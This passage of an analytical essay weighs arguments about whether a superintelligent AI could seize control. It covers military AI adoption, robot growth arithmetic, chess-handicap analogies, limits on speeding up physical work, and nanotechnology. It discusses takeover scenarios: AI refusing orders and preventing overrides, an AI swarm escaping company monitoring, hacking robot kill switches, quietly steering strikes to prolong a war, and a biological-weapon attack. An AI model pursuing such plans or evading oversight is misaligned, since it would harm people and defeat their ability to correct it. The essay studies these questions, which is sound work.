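Their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether AI will soon start improving itself very rapidly. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement. He doubts that even this would suddenly put everyone out of work. In its reply, the AI Futures Project expected self-improvement to take off within two to ten years and remove most practical limits. Alexander is closer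 to the middle in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being present in most jobs, and he guesses AI will take about ten because it has spread faster so far.

### What armies have handed over

Steckler thinks armed forces adopt new technology much too slowly for AI to gain control this way. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks, a technology from the 1970s, in its nuclear command system until 2019. In 1986 the US Air Force recommended replacing the A-10 attack aircraft, but it still flew the plane in 2025. In each case a better tool was available, but the services' priorities, their budgets and the demands of Congress conflicted.

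Steckler also says an AI could take over the arsenal only if the army first replaced much of it with machines that don't exist yet. The drones under his command needed people, and so did the helicopters. Most drones that armies describe as "AI-enabled" have a human pilot and use narrow software rather than a general-purpose model. People have to switch on the small ones by hand before they can fly and load the larger ones onto catapults.

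The war with Iran in 2026 shows that armies can adopt some kinds of AI much faster than the floppy disks suggest. A Pentagon official cited in *The State of the AI Market in Wartime* (Heffernan, 2026) said that American forces used Palantir's Maven system for strike missions against 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Software like this can spread quickly because it fits into work that officers already do and needs no new aircraft or catapults.

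An AI that chose targets for an army would have influence over it, particularly if officers had only minutes to check each choice. It would still depend on the officers to pass on its choices and on crews to carry them out. The officers might well approve a thousand plausible targets, including some bad ones, but they would probably question an order to bomb their own capital. A subtler misuse, such as choosing strikes that would prolong a war, could be harder to notice.

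Weapons that fire without a separate human decision are older than current AI. Phalanx guns on warships and Patriot missile batteries have automatic modes because people react too slowly to incoming missiles. In Ukraine, some attack drones steer themselves over the last stretch to a target the operator has picked, so they can still hit it if the radio link is jammed. Pentagon rules allow autonomous weapons as long as commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". All these systems do one narrow job, and a Patriot battery lacks the general intelligence to plan a takeover. Steckler's evidence therefore still holds for the step from advising an army to commanding its weapons directly.

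A dispute in February 2026 was a small test of Sabien's claim about withdrawal. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026) recounts that on February 27, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a threat to the supply chain and banned it from government contracts. So a government can decide very quickly to drop a major AI supplier. But the war began the next day, and Heffernan reports that the military was still using Claude in its operations. The Pentagon was also changing suppliers because one had insisted on limits, and it had other companies' models to turn to. A government would find it much harder to stop using AI altogether.

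### How long until robots outnumber people?

Even the AI Futures Project expects more barriers in the part of Alexander's path that involves factories and robots. Kaveh objects that moving and building things on such a scale is slow and hard to hide, and he criticises *AI 2027* for writing as if a superintelligence could duplicate global supply chains overnight. Delegation answers the point about secrecy but not the one about speed. In Alexander's path, companies and governments build the robots openly and want more of them, so only the final attack has to stay secret.

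In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, a hardware maker who writes as geohot (2026) describes everyday delays in making hardware. Suppliers send the wrong part, a component fails after 20 minutes, or a chip warps in the soldering oven. A chip takes three months to make and a boat from China takes three weeks, however intelligent the customer is. He calls these problems manageable and thinks machines will probably succeed humans in the long run. Such delays limit how quickly robots can multiply, but not how many there can eventually be.

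The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024, 9% more than a year earlier. There were about 8.2 billion people, or roughly 1,760 for every robot. If the number of robots grows by a fraction *g* each year and the number of people stays the same, robots catch up after

ln(1,760) / ln(1 + *g*) years.

The result is 87 years at 9% growth a year, or about 11 years with one doubling a year. If the population rises to 10 billion in the meantime, the slow case takes about two years longer and the fast one a few months longer.

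Even 9% may be too high, because factories have installed between 500,000 and 560,000 robots each year since 2021, with no clear upward trend. The federation assumes a robot lasts 12 years, so if installations stay at the 2024 figure of 542,000 a year, the number in use will level off at about 6.5 million (12 × 542,000).

But robots wouldn't have to outnumber people to make an AI independent of them. Cotra guessed that sustaining AI now takes tens of millions of people, so the table also shows how long it would take to reach 20 million robots.

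| Growth from the end of 2024 | 20 million robots | As many robots as people |
|---|---|---|
| 542,000 new robots every year | Never | Never |
| 9% a year | 17 years | 87 years |
| One doubling a year | 2 years | 11 years |

Most of the robots in this count are arms that weld or lift in a fixed place, and couldn't repair a power line or guard a prison. The count leaves out drones, driverless cars and most humanoid robots, which are more useful for a takeover and whose numbers are growing faster from a smaller base. It is therefore more useful for judging the size of the task than for predicting the date.

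Doubling the number of robots every year would be extraordinary. In the first year, factories would have to make about nine times as many robots as they did in 2024. In the last year, they would have to make more than four billion, around 50 times the number of motor vehicles the world now makes in a year. A single factory can be built that fast. In 2019, Tesla built its Shanghai car factory and delivered the first cars from it within about a year. But Tesla bought its machines from existing suppliers, and in this scenario the suppliers, mines and power stations would also have to double every year.

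In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) say they think an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening. Yet they call economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4–5% is a more reasonable expectation. At 4.5%, an economy doubles in about 16 years. Robots could multiply much faster than that while they were a small part of the economy, but not once they were most of it. If Moll and Imas are right, Alexander's robot majority won't arrive in the 2030s, although 20 million robots might.

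The law also slows the spread of robots. In Hyperdimensional's *A Cascade of Conscientiousness*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says the physical counterpart of the AI revolution "has barely begun", and names driverless taxis in a handful of American cities as one of the few real examples. It considers laws and regulations the main obstacle and has started a project to remove them. Sabien's prediction looks sound here, since people want the benefits of delegation enough to work hard at removing a barrier to it.

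### What a seizure would still have to add

The reply from delegation includes a mechanism, so it meets the sceptics' third premise better than a story in which an AI takes over the internet and then rules by some unexplained means. But it replaces that story with a different one, Alexander's, in which an AI with no talent for hacking could get as far as one that solved Zero Energy, provided that it was useful and people trusted it. The results on hacking are then weak evidence about how likely a takeover is. Better evidence would be how many weapons an AI can fire, how many power stations could run without their staff, and how often people overrule the systems they use.

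Hacking plays a smaller part in these scenarios, near the beginning and the end. Cotra's swarm would probably need it early on to escape monitoring inside the AI company. Alexander suggests that if people fit every robot with a self-destruct switch, a superintelligence might use hacking in the final stage to break the cryptography that protects the switches.

Delegated authority also falls short of control as defined earlier, because control has to survive opposition. A company whose AI runs its warehouses can't tell from an ordinary working day whether it could take them back. It finds out only when somebody gives an order that the AI doesn't want to follow. The AI then needs some way to stop people from overriding its refusal, and adoption may not have given it everything it needs to do that.

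The refusal might need other AIs to join in. Adoption would normally put several companies' systems in charge of different things in rival countries, and Alexander himself asks whether people could bargain with some of them against the rest. A swarm that had shaped every later model at one company would still face competitors' models. If those stayed loyal to people, or just had different goals, the refusal would start a conflict in which humans had AIs on their side.

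The AI would also have to deal with the weapons people had kept. *AI 2027* ends with an attack meant to leave no time for resistance. In the passage Wennerberg quotes, the AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, and they spread unnoticed. Once they have infected almost everyone, it triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones hunt down the survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

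Nuclear-armed submarines would be a hard problem for an AI trying to take control. Britain keeps at least one hidden at sea at all times. Its safe holds a handwritten letter from the prime minister, with orders for the crew in case the government has been destroyed. A hacker cannot alter that letter, and navies have spent decades trying to find such submarines, with limited success. Alexander asks whether people could threaten to have submarines destroy the data centres if an AI released a biological weapon. An AI with data centres all over the world might survive that, but it would have to find the submarines, infect or deceive their crews, or accept the losses.

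The accounts by Sabien and by Kulveit and colleagues don't depend on such an attack, because in them people may never give an order that would show whether they are still in charge. Hospitals, ministries and armies would go on using AI because stopping costs too much, and each year they would have fewer people who knew how to do the work without it. This counts as an AI takeover only if it happens against human wishes, which is hard to say of a change that people keep choosing. If they later wanted to reverse it and couldn't, they would still have been disempowered.

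## Superhuman planning in place of a described mechanism

Some people who expect an AI takeover think sceptics are wrong to ask for a mechanism at all. They make two claims, usually together. The first is that people can be confident a superintelligence would win even if they don't know how, so it hardly matters that nobody can describe the step from disruption to control. The second is that an AI that plans well enough can make up for having no soldiers, factories or money. The second claim could be wrong about an AI running on a stolen server even if the first is right about chess, where people can expect the stronger player to win without knowing the moves.

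### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, repeatedly use chess as an analogy in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An amateur who plays the best chess program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them, because anyone who could predict the program's moves could play as well as it does. If a war with a superintelligence is similar, asking for the superintelligence's plan in advance makes as little sense as asking the amateur for the program's next twenty moves.

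The loser may not recognise the winning moves. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, recounts that human professionals thought AlphaGo was making mistakes. They expected a strong player to build a visible lead in territory early, and AlphaGo didn't. People also easily explain away a gap in skill. In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky, a chess player argues at length that a more experienced opponent can't be much better than he is, then refuses to bet that he can beat that opponent.

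On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives another reason for not naming a method. Suppose someone tells a man that the CIA could kill him if it wanted to, and he demands one way it could do so. When he is told that an agent could shoot him in the chest, he answers that he will wear a bulletproof vest. The conversation then turns to small arms and the quality of vests, although the man's real mistake came much earlier.

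Alexander is right that a flaw in one example doesn't refute the general claim. But people think the CIA could kill someone because they know it has agents, guns and money. The AI that the sceptics are asking about is more like an agency with only a telephone line. Even the CIA can fail to kill someone protected by a state. A Senate inquiry found evidence of at least eight CIA plots to kill Fidel Castro between 1960 and 1965, all of which failed.

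Confidence about chess also rests on a record. Chess players have Elo ratings, which summarise their past results. A player rated *d* points below an opponent should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points per game. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, estimates his own rating at about 1100 and that of the program Stockfish 14 at 3549. The difference is 2,449 points, so the formula gives him about one chance in 1.3 million. Nobody has to know a single move to work this out, but somebody had to play the many games behind the ratings. There are no ratings for taking over countries.

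Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of the book, lists further differences. Both chess players see the whole board, and the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead. The players also start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game, whereas a rogue AI would start far behind governments and large companies. Kaveh's complaint about extrapolating from computers to the physical world also applies here, because a program can play a whole game of chess inside a computer.

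An argument that needs no mechanism is also hard to refute. Whenever a sceptic shows that one route fails, a defender of the argument can reply that a superintelligence would find another. The same reply would equally support the claim that a superintelligence could travel faster than light, so it needs a limit. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* suggests the laws of physics, which will constrain a superintelligence as they constrain people. This limit is sensible but rules out little, since no law of physics forbids a takeover.

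Evidence could count against the argument if its defenders said beforehand what they expected to see. If planning beats resources, stronger models should do steadily better than weaker ones in contests with hidden information, human opponents and too little money. For example, AISI could run Zero Energy again with a security team on duty, and armies could give AI the weaker side in war games. If each new model were much better at mathematics and programming but hardly better at such contests, that would be good evidence that the skill doesn't carry over. A few blunders would not be enough, because an AI can have weaknesses and still win. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* points out that Stockfish misjudges some simple drawn positions, yet it can beat any human.

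### Playing without a queen

Chess offers a rough test of the second claim, because a strong player can accept a handicap by starting without a piece. titotal played games against the chess program Stockfish with certain pieces removed from its side, and won about 90% of the time when it had no queen. By the usual count, a queen is worth nine of a full side's 39 points. He avoided clever tactics and exchanged pieces whenever he could, because the program had fewer ways to trap him on an emptier board.

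When Stockfish played without a rook, he lost about 20 games before he drew one, and played another 30 before he won. He had done far better when Stockfish lacked two bishops, although these are worth only a point more than a rook. He explains that a rook starts in a corner and usually matters late in the game, so he was in effect playing the opening on equal terms. Much of humanity's advantage over a hidden AI might also be of little use early on, since an army can't act against an opponent that nobody has noticed.

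Stockfish is a weak test because its developers built it to play with a full set of pieces. The open-source project Leela Chess Zero has since trained bots specifically to play with pieces missing, using a model that imitates human players as the opponent, and these bots are much harder to beat.

| Missing piece | Program | Human opponent | Result for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | Stockfish 14 | titotal, rated about 1100 | Won about 90% |
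| Two bishops | Stockfish 14 | titotal | Won about 50% |
| Rook | Stockfish 14 | titotal | Won about 2% |
| Queen | Leela | Players on the website Lichess, blitz | Broke even at a Lichess rating of 2607 to 2767 |
| Rook | Leela | Hikaru Nakamura, blitz | Lost 4.5–9.5 |
| Knight | Leela | Hikaru Nakamura, blitz | Lost 2–14 |
| Knight | Leela | Awonder Liang, mixed speeds | 1 win, 7 draws, 6 losses |

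Nakamura is one of the strongest blitz players in the world. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports Nakamura's scores, along with a match he drew at queen odds in bullet chess, which is faster than blitz. By the Elo formula, a 14–2 score means that Leela without a knight played about 340 points better than he did. The break-even ratings come from a survey of games in March and April 2025, which Kaufman cites in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*. The higher rating is for games in which Leela moved first. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) puts the necessary strength close to that of an International Master, the title below grandmaster.

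These results badly weaken titotal's example. He used his wins at queen odds to argue that no plan can overcome a large enough shortage of resources, but a program trained for the handicap now beats players far stronger than he is. More generally, it is risky to infer what a future AI couldn't do from the failures of one that nobody had trained for the task.

The time limit accounts for part of Leela's success. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Liang drew four and lost six of the ten games he played with three minutes a side plus two seconds a move, so he must have won one and drawn three of his other four games. The statistics from casual games probably also overstate the program's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people stop playing or choose a harder setting once they win consistently, and that they copy the bot's speed and so play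 worse than usual.

The general point also holds, because some handicaps are too big for any program to overcome. One commenter on that data, who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess in their life, reports playing Leela without its bishops and knights and beating it within nine games by avoiding mistakes and exchanging pieces. A lone king can't win, because it can't give checkmate.

It is hard to say which handicap an AI would face. American military spending in 2024 was 158 times the proceeds of the Binance theft. If chess pieces were allotted in proportion to money, an AI with those proceeds would have a king and a quarter of a pawn against a full set. But captured chess pieces leave the board, whereas in war opposing forces can change sides. Clive's troops won at Plassey partly because one of the enemy's commanders had done so. Shogi, the Japanese form of chess, is a better model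 in this respect because players can return captured pieces to the board as their own.

titotal agrees that secrets, defections and new technology favour the cleverer side, and thinks the resource gap could still be overwhelming if people caught a rogue AI early. One of his readers replied that no superintelligence would let people find out about the fight until it had already secured victory. That may be so, but an AI that stays hidden until it has enough pieces still has to get the pieces. This takes the argument back to recruits, secret purchases and delegation, where the details matter again.

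Humans could also use AI advice. Understanding AI's review points out that an amateur can get about an even chance against a chess program by playing the moves of a second copy. The relevant contest is then between the best AI and people advised by the second-best. Like Buterin's argument about defenders, this reply works only if the adviser is honest.

### Planning over years

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that AI has the least to gain in long-term strategy. They distinguish short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or winning a chess game, from long-term ones, such as running a country. People can judge a bridge design on its merits, but they can't judge a strategy with confidence until somebody has carried it out. Barak and Edelman accept that AI may far surpass people at short-term goals, but they expect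 much smaller gains at long-term ones because the world is too chaotic for anybody to predict far ahead. Elaborate weather models, for example, beat simple ones for days or weeks, and then the advantage fades.

They also cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests of cognitive ability. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, the heads of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. If raw mental ability were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. But in the same table, the heads of the smallest companies averaged only about 0.4, so the leaders with more to manage scored higher. And we can't infer much about a mind far outside the human range from differences among Swedes.

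Another of their arguments concerns training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from rewards. If the reward comes only after *H* steps, and each step has a chance *p* of leading to a dead end, the system gets a useful signal with probability (1 − *p*)*ᴴ*. With a 1% chance of a dead end at each step, the probability is about 0.004% for 1,000 steps.

This argument looks weaker than it did in 2022, when reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy given only the final objective. Such a run takes many steps, but the model can test each one and back up when it fails. So Zero Energy is closer to what Barak and Edelman call a short-term goal, since the model either has the password hash or it doesn't. Luna's struggling shop has no such test and fits their prediction better, but it is only one case.

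Forecasting tests bear on the claim more directly. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks models and people about events that haven't happened yet. In October 2025 the institute reported that superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, still beat the best model, but that models were improving fast enough to match them around the end of 2026. Even a clear win for AI on questions about only the next few weeks or months would be little evidence against Barak and Edelman's claim. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' predictions of political events about five years ahead were little better than chance, and nobody knows how much further ahead a superintelligence could predict.

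But an AI might not need to look that far ahead if it has a slight edge that it can use repeatedly. Suppose a conflict consists of 1,000 small, independent contests, and whoever wins most of them wins overall. An AI with a 51% chance of winning each contest wins overall about 73% of the time, and one with a 55% chance does so more than 99.9% of the time. This is a serious gap in Barak and Edelman's argument, although they have two answers. People assisted by AI might have the same edge. The calculation also holds only if no single loss is fatal, and a hidden AI could lose everything the first time somebody noticed it.

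### What thinking can't speed up

Fodor's argument about research, which doesn't depend on forecasting, is that something other than the number and intelligence of researchers often sets the pace of progress, such as the quality of the data they can collect. He points out that scientists publish more than a hundred times as many papers a year as they did about seventy years ago, yet science has not clearly progressed any faster. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, overtook all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, but an artificial scientist can't do "research against itself" because it has to find its answers by testing things in the world. A new drug has to go through years of tests in living bodies, and Fodor thinks a biological weapon would need tests too if it had to work the first time.

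Moderna and American government scientists settled on the design of their COVID-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Testing and manufacturing took until December. That is extremely fast for a vaccine, so urgency and money can greatly shorten the physical work, but that work still took up almost all of the eleven months, and thinking took up very little.

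Engineers have a formula for this, known as Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes time *T*, of which a share *s* is physical work that thought can't speed up, and that AI does the rest *k* times faster. The project now takes

*T* × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that a superintelligence would think at least 10,000 times faster than people. The F-35 fighter, Fodor's example, took about fifteen years to develop. If half of that time went to physical work, which faster thinking doesn't shorten, a superintelligence would still need seven and a half years. It would need a year and a half if the physical share were a tenth, and about eight weeks if it were a hundredth. Thinking another thousand times faster would hardly change these figures.

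The dispute is therefore about *s*, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence could make it very small. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that an AI could run many tests at once and untangle the results afterwards, which is worthwhile if thinking takes few resources. An AI could also build faster equipment for experiments. For example, it could order one bacterium that makes all the drugs it wants to test, instead of requesting each drug separately from a laboratory.

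Computation has replaced some experiments before. A reader of Fodor's critique cited AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program that in 2020 learned to predict the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratories can measure them. Measuring one shape can take a laboratory months or years. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 shapes that laboratories had measured over about half a century. It shows that an AI can get much more out of existing data than people do, which should worry anyone who expects slow experiments to hold an AI back, but it is a less helpful precedent where nobody has collected the data.

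Construction leaves less room for clever shortcuts. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* responds to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who imagined self-replicating robot factories quickly covering the Nevada desert. This scenario faces the same difficulty as doubling the number of robots every year, because mines and suppliers have to grow just as fast. Better planning could remove much of the waste, but people or machines would still have to mine the ore.

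### Nanotechnology as the standard placeholder

Molecular nanotechnology would avoid nearly all of these delays, which is probably why it appears in so many takeover stories. The idea comes mainly from the engineer Eric Drexler, whose 1992 book *Nanosystems* analyses machines that assemble molecules piece by piece. To fill the gap in a takeover story, such machines would have to copy themselves from common materials, draw their own power, build useful things on command and do all this before anyone could stop them.

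The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes microscopic factories that live on sunlight and air, double in number every hour and join up to build things as large as power plants. At that rate, one machine weighing a trillionth of a gram would become about 1,200 tonnes of machines in 70 hours if it never ran short of materials. The AI would need no mines, suppliers or human workers. In one version, the machines drift through the air until nearly everyone has inhaled one, then all release a lethal dose of botulinum toxin at once.

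Yudkowsky and Soares think this kind of nanotechnology is possible because living things already do much of what it requires. Algae are tiny solar-powered factories that can double in number in less than a day, and the ribosomes inside cells assemble proteins to order. Evolution can only make small changes that help immediately, so they expect a deliberate designer to do far better, using bonds much stronger than those that hold proteins in shape. They add that their case doesn't depend on nanotechnology, because a superintelligence would win without it.

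Research on such machines has gone badly. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, by a computational physicist, traces a project begun in the early 2000s to build a nanofactory out of diamond-like materials. One of the project's papers simulated a single step, in which a tool places two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and releases them. The atoms needed less energy to come away with the tool than to stay on the surface, and the better of two designs failed in four out of five simulations. Two of the tools would also fuse if they touched. A later paper claimed that the better design worked every time, but the physicist doubts this.

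Only one team in the project did experiments. Its leader, Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, says that after ten months the team had only a few blurred images of the diamond surface, and it switched to silicon. The project had scheduled the first three of its four stages before 2023. Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. The physicist expects nanotechnology to take at least 60 more years at the current pace, if it is possible at all.

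The physicist and one reader both thought there was about a 95% chance that some self-replicating machine more impressive than bacteria is possible, but they disagreed about how soon an AI could make one. The reader thought a million superintelligences would have perhaps a 50% chance of building a very powerful nanofactory within a few years. The physicist replied that if the superintelligences relied on people in laboratories, they would have to work at a human pace, and if they wanted an automated laboratory, people would first have to build it. The reader's estimate assumed "an obedient human nation of servants", and an AI with such a nation would already have much of the control that nanotechnology was supposed to explain.

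They also disagree about whether anyone would notice. The supplement cites a calculation by Robert Freitas, a colleague of Drexler's, that tiny airborne machines could black out the sky in less than three days. According to jrin771's *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, Freitas himself concluded that runaway machines would give off so much heat that people could easily detect and stop them. But detection would be little help if it left only a day or two to respond.

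Nobody has shown that such machines are impossible, but that does not show that a particular AI could build them in time. For questions like this, Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes that researchers define one technology exactly, state how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what equipment they can use, and then estimate how long the work would take. For nanotechnology, the estimate would have to cover the failed experiments as well as the final design, and it would replace the placeholder with a claim that chemists could check.

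### From proofs to the physical world

The strongest recent evidence for superhuman thinking comes from mathematics. In 2026 AI solved some of the subject's most famous open problems, and in November mathematicians used AI to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alexander notes on Astral Codex Ten that the objections changed quickly. People would have called his idea about the robots' self-destruct switches unrealistic one week and said the next week that they had already allowed for it.

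This should make people more cautious about declaring a problem too hard for AI. But mathematics is more like chess than like taking over a country. The rules are known, no information is hidden and no opponent interferes. A mathematician or a program can check a proof without building anything, and many failed attempts do no harm. An AI that tries to take over a country may get only one attempt, and it can't test the plan on a real country first.

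Barak and Edelman also predicted that AI would excel at work people can judge on its merits, and a proof is a clear example. The results in mathematics therefore do little to settle whether Barak and Edelman are right about long-term strategy, since we would expect those results either way. But the results do count against one of the essay's assumptions. A reader had objected that science can also need long-term vision, citing the Poincaré conjecture. Richard Hamilton outlined an approach to it that Grigori Perelman turned into a proof some two decades later. If AI can now do the work of both, at least some plans that take people decades are within its reach, provided it can check them by thought alone.

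Some physical problems can be solved partly by mathematics. Breaking a code is pure mathematics, and an AI that broke one could open whatever it protected. Chemistry is harder. Physicists know the equations that govern atoms, but computers can't solve them exactly for anything large. A better approximation method would be a mathematical discovery, and it could replace many experiments. But the AI still couldn't use it to learn whether a sample was contaminated, how a general would react to a threat, or when a shipment of steel would arrive.
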